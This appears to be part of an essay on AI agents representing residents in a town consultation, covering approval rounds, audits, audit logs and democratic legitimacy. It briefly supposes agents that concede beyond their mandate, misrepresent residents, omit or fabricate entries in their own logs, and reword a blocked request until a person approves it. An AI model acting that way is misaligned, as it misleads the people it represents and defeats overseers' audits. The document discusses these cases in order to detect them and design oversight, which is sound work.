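Waiting for people to reply slows the process much more than the time they spend reading. Agents can exchange five rounds of messages in minutes. If all 100 residents must approve something in a round, and each has a 95% chance of replying within a day, the chance that everyone replies in time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If only ten residents have something to approve, the chance is about 60%. Each round therefore needs a deadline, and anyone who misses it keeps their last approved position. With two-day deadlines, five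 rounds take ten days.

For Mill Street, I would require approval for the opening statement, concessions and new questions, followed by a one-week window for objections. Vera's agent could draft her opening statement at the end of the interview and let her correct and approve it then, without having to email her later. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to* (2026) describes a similar approach in Dembrane, a Dutch tool that transcribes and analyses conversations at public events while the participants are still in the room to challenge its interpretation. Vera's approval would also make it easier to argue that the statement is hers. That could matter in California, where in September 2026 the governor approved SB 1159, the bill on AI systems and public participation described earlier.

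Selective approval works only if the software recognizes when a message makes a concession. An ordinary program can detect a changed number or vote, but it could easily miss a sentence such as "Vera could manage with a bay nearby". The software should also show Vera a few routine messages at random. Checking three a week would take her three more minutes.

The town can also limit the agents' speed. It could publish their messages once a day, so people have time to step in between rounds. It could also cap the number of messages an agent may send between its resident's checks, for example at ten. An agent that reached the cap would keep its position but add nothing. This would prevent an abandoned agent from arguing for weeks, but it would also restrict the agent of someone in hospital. The council should therefore let residents ask for an exception.

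### Withdrawing a contribution

A program can remove a withdrawn ballot and recount in seconds, but a discussion is harder to repair. Suppose Vera's agent gave up the disabled bay on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the other agents agreed to put a loading bay there. Deleting Tuesday's message leaves the loading bay in the plan. The town would have to return to the last draft before the concession and let the agents continue from there. To avoid restarting for every complaint, it can collect corrections until the review window closes and rerun the discussion once, from the earliest draft affected.

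*New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports on the state attorney general's review of 17,419 comments about an air quality permit for a data centre. Several public officials told the attorney general that they hadn't authorized comments submitted in their names. About 60% of the comments contained the same supportive form letter, and about 4,700 others, most of them opposed to the permit, came from 17 internet addresses.

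He asked the environment department to preserve its records, set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified. He advised it to consider reopening the comment period if it couldn't verify them. He stressed that his letter didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment. Setting comments aside is better than deleting them, because some people who send a form letter agree with all of it. Mill Street could publish its result with and without the disputed contributions, since the dispute matters much less if the same plan wins both times.

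### Random audits

The town can also select contributions at random and ask the residents concerned whether they are accurate. If 5% of contributions misrepresent someone, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misrepresentation (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 45%, and the town would need 299 checks to bring it back to 95%.

The auditor has to sample from the whole list of contributions. Suppose 100 agents each wrote 36 messages, and five of them got every message wrong while the rest made no errors. Then 5% of the 3,600 messages would be wrong, and a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including an error. If the auditor saved effort by choosing ten residents at random and checking six messages from each, the chance would be only 42%, because all ten might have agents that made no errors. The 20 residents who use the disabled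 bays need a larger sample of their own, since only about 12 of the 59 checks would concern them.

Vera should state her view before she sees the contribution, because a fluent text can seem right once she has read it. She then says whether the contribution is accurate and whether it leaves out anything important. The auditor can test how carefully people check by showing volunteers some contributions with deliberate errors, provided the altered texts never enter the consultation. If people catch 80% of these errors, 59 checks have about a 91% chance of finding a real problem, and the town needs 74 to reach 95%. Zhao proposes testing audits of agents' records similarly, by planting known violations.

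Many people won't reply when asked whether they authorized a comment. After the campaign of 20,000 comments against the Los Angeles rules on gas appliances, the air district contacted roughly 175 people, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it, as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports. The unauthorized share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from less than 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had authorized their comment, to almost 99%, if none of them had. The district reasonably said that it couldn't draw a definite conclusion.

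On Mill Street, suppose 40 of the 59 people sampled reply and two report a misrepresentation. That is 5% of the replies, but the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 3% to 36%, depending on how many of the other 19 were misrepresented. People with bad agents may be more eager to reply, or they may never check what was said for them. Replacing silent residents with willing ones would fill the quota but hide this possible bias. The town should instead telephone or visit those who don't reply, pay everyone for their time, and publish both ends of the range.

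If several errors have the same cause, such as a faulty model update, the auditor should check every contribution it could have affected.

### The record an auditor needs

Vera can tell the auditor that a contribution is wrong, but the auditor needs records to find out why and whether her agent had permission. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. By that standard, "Our agents respect residents' wishes" is too vague to check. The town could instead claim that every concession in June was within the resident's mandate at the time or had the resident's prior approval. One unauthorized concession would disprove this claim, but supporting it would require evidence about every concession that month. If a necessary record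 is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the record.

For Mill Street, the record could look like this:

| What to record | Who keeps it | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in force at each action | Vera's provider, with a fingerprint held by the council | Auditor reads the relevant clauses |
| Version of the agent's memory | Vera's provider, with a fingerprint held by the council | Auditor reads only the entries behind a sampled message |
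| Model version and instructions | The provider | No personal data |
| Messages, with times | The consultation server | Council sees only what the agent submitted |
| Concessions, with what the agent received in return | The consultation server, with the agent's reason | Hide other people's private limits |
| Approvals, refusals and unanswered requests | A server the agent can't alter | Record the decision, not Vera's private reasons |

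A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. If the text changes, so does the code. The council can store the fingerprint of Vera's mandate without reading the mandate, and the auditor can later confirm that nobody has edited it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints of the permissions and rules that applied at each decision, so that outsiders can reconstruct how the system reached that decision. The entry should also identify the agent separately from Vera. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that services often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it.

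The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping the log, because if it leaves out a message, the remaining entries may still pass every check for tampering. In an experiment Zhao cites, a protected log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them. The consultation server should therefore keep its own copy of each message. It should also send Vera a signed receipt, so that the council can't quietly lose her contribution. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an existing model for this, a Google protocol for agents' purchases that ties the user's signed authorization to the exact contents of the transaction and returns a receipt.

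Each approval must also be linked to the exact contents approved. If Vera approves deliveries until noon and her agent changes this to two o'clock, her approval no longer matches the text. The record should also include failed attempts to get approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites a blocked email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If Vera refused a concession twice and accepted a reworded version the third time, a log of only successful approvals would not show the pressure on her. Even a complete log can't show whether she understood what she approved.

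Record-keeping need not slow the agents down. In tests of a tool built by some of the *Auditable Agents* researchers, checking and recording an action added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. But the researchers haven't yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system. *Right to History* (2026) finds that existing agent software sets rules for agents without keeping a lasting record that outsiders can verify.

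Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao gives 2 December 2027 as the date this requirement starts for one of the two main groups of such systems. Whether an agent like Vera's would count as high-risk depends on its use. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so the town has to specify those records in its contract with the supplier.

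Detailed records can endanger the people they are meant to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, but they don't resolve the conflict. On Mill Street, the auditor should open private entries only for sampled contributions and only with the resident's permission, and the town should delete the records once the challenge period ends. Someone who suspects that an entry reads "walks with a frame" could check the guess by computing the fingerprint of those words and comparing it with the entry's. Adding a secret random string to each entry before computing its fingerprint prevents this. If Vera declines to open an entry, the auditor should respect that and mark the check as undecidable.

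## Judging whether the consultation is legitimate

Even if an auditor confirmed that every agent kept to its mandate, Colin could still question whether the decision is legitimate and ask why he should accept a plan that takes 15 parking spaces from his street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe it has the right to decide. In the normative sense, it has to meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Surveys can measure only what people believe. If residents are content with the consultation because nobody told them that their agents had given up the disabled bays, the consultation is legitimate in Weber's sense but hard to justify.

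### Procedure, results and reasoning

According to some theories, a decision is legitimate simply because a fair process produced it. The philosopher David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Delegation can help treat people as equals by giving Nadia, who works nights, a hearing she would otherwise miss. But her agent must have as much influence as anyone else's, and she must have authorized it. John Locke thought that people could consent to a government tacitly. Rousseau thought that tacit consent was not enough and that nobody's will could be represented at all. If Rousseau was right, neither Nadia's agent nor her councillor can make the plan legitimate.

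Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results. If Nadia tells the council that the walk to the bus stop is dark, the council can do something about it. The best-known mathematical argument for trusting large groups is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether removing the kerbs would cause more accidents. If each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

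Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask what would happen to the theorem if language models stood in for the citizens. The answer depends on how many agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 101 agents don't know their citizen's view and all give the same default answer, which also has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right only about 73% of the time. With 40 such agents, the figure falls to about 60%, no better than a single answer from the model.

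But Vera and Colin disagree about what a good result would be, and most of what divides Mill Street isn't factual. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron raised a related objection to utilitarian theories, which justify a decision by its total benefit. They argued that this justification offers little to the people who lose, though it may convince those who gain.

In deliberative theories, legitimacy comes from citizens reasoning with one another, and delegation damages this kind of legitimacy most. Cristina Lafont argues that treating citizens as suppliers of information overlooks the justification others owe them. Suppose Marta's agent gives Vera's agent an excellent reason for moving the crossing. The plan may improve, but nobody has justified it to Vera until she hears the reason. Low and colleagues call the general problem a "legitimacy gap": representation lets very large groups reach decisions,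 but the representatives decide in place of the people they represent.

### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare being represented with speaking for themselves. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. The 746 participants came from an online panel, with quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant helped divide a budget by three different methods, in random order and on a different AI policy topic each time.

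In one process, the participant joined a written discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, added four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget.

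Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking oneself. That figure comes from only one of their satisfaction measures. The table gives the advantage over the single AI on each measure, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Represented by an agent | Speaking oneself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
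| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction in a final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Procedural justice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants answered procedural justice questions about whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information, and whether they had influenced the outcome. The difference in scores between speaking for oneself and having an agent was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12). Speaking for oneself may well have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

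People who thought their agent had represented them accurately still tended to prefer speaking for themselves. Anthis and colleagues found that perceived accuracy, and whether the agent had said things the participant wouldn't say, explained almost none of the satisfaction gap. People may therefore want more than faithfulness, and one participant described having "no agency in the discussion". A single rating at the end of the study may also have been too crude to detect the effect of accuracy. Some of the gap may come from weak advocacy, since people with less cooperative agents leaned more toward being represented. Someone whose agent was "steamrolled", as one participant put it, might be happier with a tougher one.

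The study can't show what people lose by missing a public meeting, because those who spoke for themselves did so among AI agents. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, they were evenly split between preferring that discussion and preferring to have an agent. Some had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, so a human discussion might have suited them better. Others liked their agent because it spared them a harsh debate.

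Participants changed their own budgets significantly more after speaking for themselves, by 1.5 percentage points. A deliberative theorist would welcome the direction of that difference, but it is small. People also changed their budgets after the single AI process, which involved no discussion, so a change after the other processes doesn't prove that someone else's argument persuaded them.

### AI that represents people or helps them judge

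People seem warier of AI representatives when asked about them in general. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, almost half (49.7%) wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI explaining the issues. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, and 3.7% wanted an AI to. On a separate question, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would be comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place.

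The Collective Intelligence Project uses "empowerment" for AI that helps people judge and "surrender" for AI that decides for them or represents them. Vera's agent fits partly into both categories, because it helps her judge the kerb proposal by explaining it and asking what she thinks, and then speaks for her. The published wording doesn't mention a mandate or a chance to correct the agent. It also puts an AI that decides in the same category as one that makes a case to a council, though the two are very different. The gap between 26.6% and 9.5% suggests that people may mind being absent more than having help with their arguments.

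The respondents came from an online panel, and 67% were under 35, so the survey is a poor guide to what people of Vera's age want. The Collective Intelligence Project itself says the survey isn't a representative poll. Participants in the American study had tried an agent before they rated it, which may partly explain why they were more positive.

### The case against AI proxies

Lazar and Manuali judge AI proxies by six benefits of democracy. Democracy affirms that citizens are equals, authorizes those who hold power, and lets people develop civic virtue by taking part. It also gives losers a reason to accept defeat, allows opponents to change one another's minds, and draws on everyone's knowledge. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents can predict people's judgments reliably, but they argue that several of these benefits would be lost even if the agents were accurate.

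They say that nobody becomes a better citizen by leaving politics to software. An agent trained on a survey also treats its citizen's preferences as fixed, although they accept that going back to the citizen several times could solve this. They see a more fundamental problem in citizens not meeting each other. If Colin changes his mind after Vera tells him what a walk from round the corner is like for her, he has learned something about Vera as well as about parking. They add that political argument reveals hidden information and inspires new proposals, and they doubt that agents working from existing preferences would do the same.

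Their argument about losers depends on how the town reaches its result. Anyone can follow a majority vote, but Colin can't inspect how a language model arrived at a consensus statement. If an ordinary program counts the ballots by a published rule, he can check the count, though he would still have to trust that a model filled in his neighbours' ballots correctly.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested what helps people accept a vote they lost in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They had 181 American online workers vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and arranged for everyone to lose every vote. About half had previously done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI. About half saw a display that placed other participants on a scale of predicted support, where they could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

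The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations but had no significant effect on most other measures. Some people who were interviewed but didn't see the display called the system a "black box".

For Mill Street, the combination of interview and display matters most, because everyone with an agent will have been interviewed. Among interviewed people, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took it harder when the decision went against them. The estimate is uncertain, and nobody's wages depended on the votes. Still, a thorough interview might make it harder for Colin to accept losing his parking spaces. The town could play him recordings of neighbours who agreed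 to share their reasons, but it shouldn't expect this to win him over.

### Compared with what people have now

For many residents of Mill Street, an agent does not replace a face-to-face encounter, because they would not have had one anyway. Town halls and public hearings favour people with time and confidence, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* lists working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers among those they exclude. Without an agent, the council would probably not hear from Nadia at all.

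This is a good reply to Lazar and Manuali as long as the agents bring in people who would otherwise stay away. If the residents who used to come to meetings send agents too, the few existing encounters will disappear, so the town should keep its public meeting and ask agent users whether they responded to the last consultation. Agents also don't help people who stay silent because they expect the council to ignore them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything.

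Elected representatives also deliberate in their voters' absence. If absence made a decision illegitimate, every parliament would be illegitimate. Rousseau might accept that conclusion, but few others would. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent people badly and that AI agents could follow people's preferences more closely. They think the experiment is worth running, but conclude that AI political representatives seem "a bad idea" on first principles.

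But a councillor has to defend her votes in public and can lose her seat. Vera can dismiss her agent, whether it acts as a delegate or a trustee, but nobody can hold it responsible the way voters hold a politician responsible. This matters less in a consultation because the councillors still make the decision and answer for it at the next election. If the agents' votes were binding, nobody would answer for the decision.

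### Participation, equality and deliberation

Tessler and colleagues use the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" to explain why these goals conflict. Fishkin argued that it is hard to include everyone, give everyone an equal say and have people think carefully, all at once. An election includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters needn't have thought about the issues. In an online forum, many people can discuss an issue, but organized groups may dominate. A deliberative poll gives its participants time and an equal voice, but leaves out almost everyone else.

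Tessler and colleagues hope that AI mediation will let far more people deliberate on equal terms. AI representatives could include even more, because citizens wouldn't need to be present. But the agents would do most of the deliberating. The town may therefore appear to have solved the trilemma when it has only replaced citizens' deliberation with an imitation.

A small meeting of citizens also has drawbacks that its participants may not notice. If 30 of 1,000 residents spend a weekend together, they may come to trust one another and agree on a plan, but the other 970 have to live with the plan without having shared the experience. Tessler and colleagues think that people comparing meetings with digital deliberation should consider the drawbacks for those left out of the meeting. An agent would at least tell the group what those people need, even if it couldn't give them the experience of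 being there.

### Deliberation at machine speed

Slow deliberation can do harm too. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates used public consultation to work out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes a group statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and agents on Mill Street could finish their discussion in a morning.

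In "What Time Is It?" (1997), Sheldon Wolin argues that democratic politics needs a leisurely pace because people have to deliberate before they act, and that the economy and popular culture move much faster. William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) argues that a faster society favours executives, who can act quickly, over legislatures, which need time to debate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that understanding other people and rethinking one's position can't be rushed without losing the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. It concludes that AI should speed up people's access to information and leave them time to think.

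Two agents can exchange reasons for a minute without persuading any citizen. An agent's change of position is also not good evidence that it met a strong argument, since agents in the experiments described earlier often changed sides without reading anyone else's contribution. But the reasons may still persuade people later. Vera's agent could collect the three best arguments against her position overnight, and she could spend a week thinking about them and talking to Marta. The review windows described earlier give her time to catch errors, but to reconsider her view as well, she needs the arguments well before the window closes.

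The public must also be able to follow the discussion. If 100 agents each write 36 messages, reading all 3,600 at a minute each takes 60 hours, so publishing the full log isn't enough. Tessler and colleagues propose combining opinions in stages. For 1,000 residents, an AI mediator would write a statement for each of 100 groups of ten, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Vera could trace her own contribution to the final statement by reading 30 short texts instead of 1,000: the ten opinions in her group, the ten group statements in her cluster, and the ten cluster statements.

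This method could easily lose a scattered minority. If 20 of the 1,000 residents depend on disabled bays and the town forms groups of ten at random, about 17 of them will be the only such person in their group. The mediator could leave out the bays in all 17 groups because the other nine members hadn't mentioned them. The town should therefore send residents' red lines to the final stage separately, so that those of all 20 are included.

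People also need to know the reasons for a result in order to contest it. In interviews after the losers' consent experiment, participants asked to see who had voted which way and to hear the counterarguments, and one wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". The council can provide an explanation of that length for every proposal it rejects.

Officials may also be tempted to run the agents again if they dislike the result, because these consultations are easy to repeat. Suppose each run independently has a 20% chance of favouring the officials' preferred plan. The chance that at least one of five runs favours it is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The town should announce the question, the voting rule and the number of runs beforehand, then publish every run. Scheuerman's concern applies here too. If council staff can produce "the residents' view" in an afternoon, councillors may find it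 hard to disagree with it by the time they debate the plan.

Officials may also mistake the agents' agreement for the residents' consent. If 1,000 agents accept a plan but only 200 residents have read it, the other 800 have given at most tacit consent, so the council should describe the plan as advice. The public seems similarly cautious, since only 13.5% of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by AI.

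### From advice to binding decisions

Writers who disagree about AI in democracy mostly agree that its role in a decision should shrink as the stakes rise. Lazar and Manuali think that equality and authorization matter more for the use of state power than for small choices. They would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them where citizens look for information and debate informally. Tessler and colleagues are more hopeful about AI mediation, but they too treat its output as proposals that people can change or reject. They see neighbourhood associations and school boards as some of the most practical places to start. The Collective Intelligence Project asked survey respondents to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

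A town could use agents in several ways:

| Use | Who decides | What the town needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts Vera's response | Vera decides what to send | Her approval of the text |
| Agents discuss a plan and advise the council | Councillors | A traceable result, and public reasons for the final decision |
| Agents vote on how to spend a small budget | The voting rule, unless someone objects in time | Prior agreement to the rule, a count that anyone can check, and time to object |
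| Agents cast binding votes on rules or rights | The agents | Evidence of legitimacy that no study described here provides |

The first two uses are fairly easy to defend because a person who can be held responsible still makes the decision. The third is reasonable for decisions about planters and benches. Even perfectly accurate agents wouldn't be enough to justify the fourth, because accuracy doesn't answer the objections about people on the losing side or citizens who never meet.

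The town should judge the stakes by how much the worst-affected person could lose and how easily it could reverse the decision, rather than by the size of the budget. Moving a disabled parking bay costs only a few thousand pounds, but it may determine whether Vera can do her own shopping, and the town can't undo a winter she has spent indoors. Councillors should therefore decide about the bay. A vote among agents could settle where the planters go, because the town can move them next spring.

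Advice can also become binding in practice. If the council adopts the agents' plan in ten consultations out of ten, councillors may have stopped deciding, even if the advice is officially non-binding. The plans could also all have been good, so the record doesn't prove a problem. But the council should publish how often it departs from the agents' advice, and its reasons for following or rejecting it. If its only reason for following the advice is that the agents agreed, it should hold the process to the standard for binding votes.
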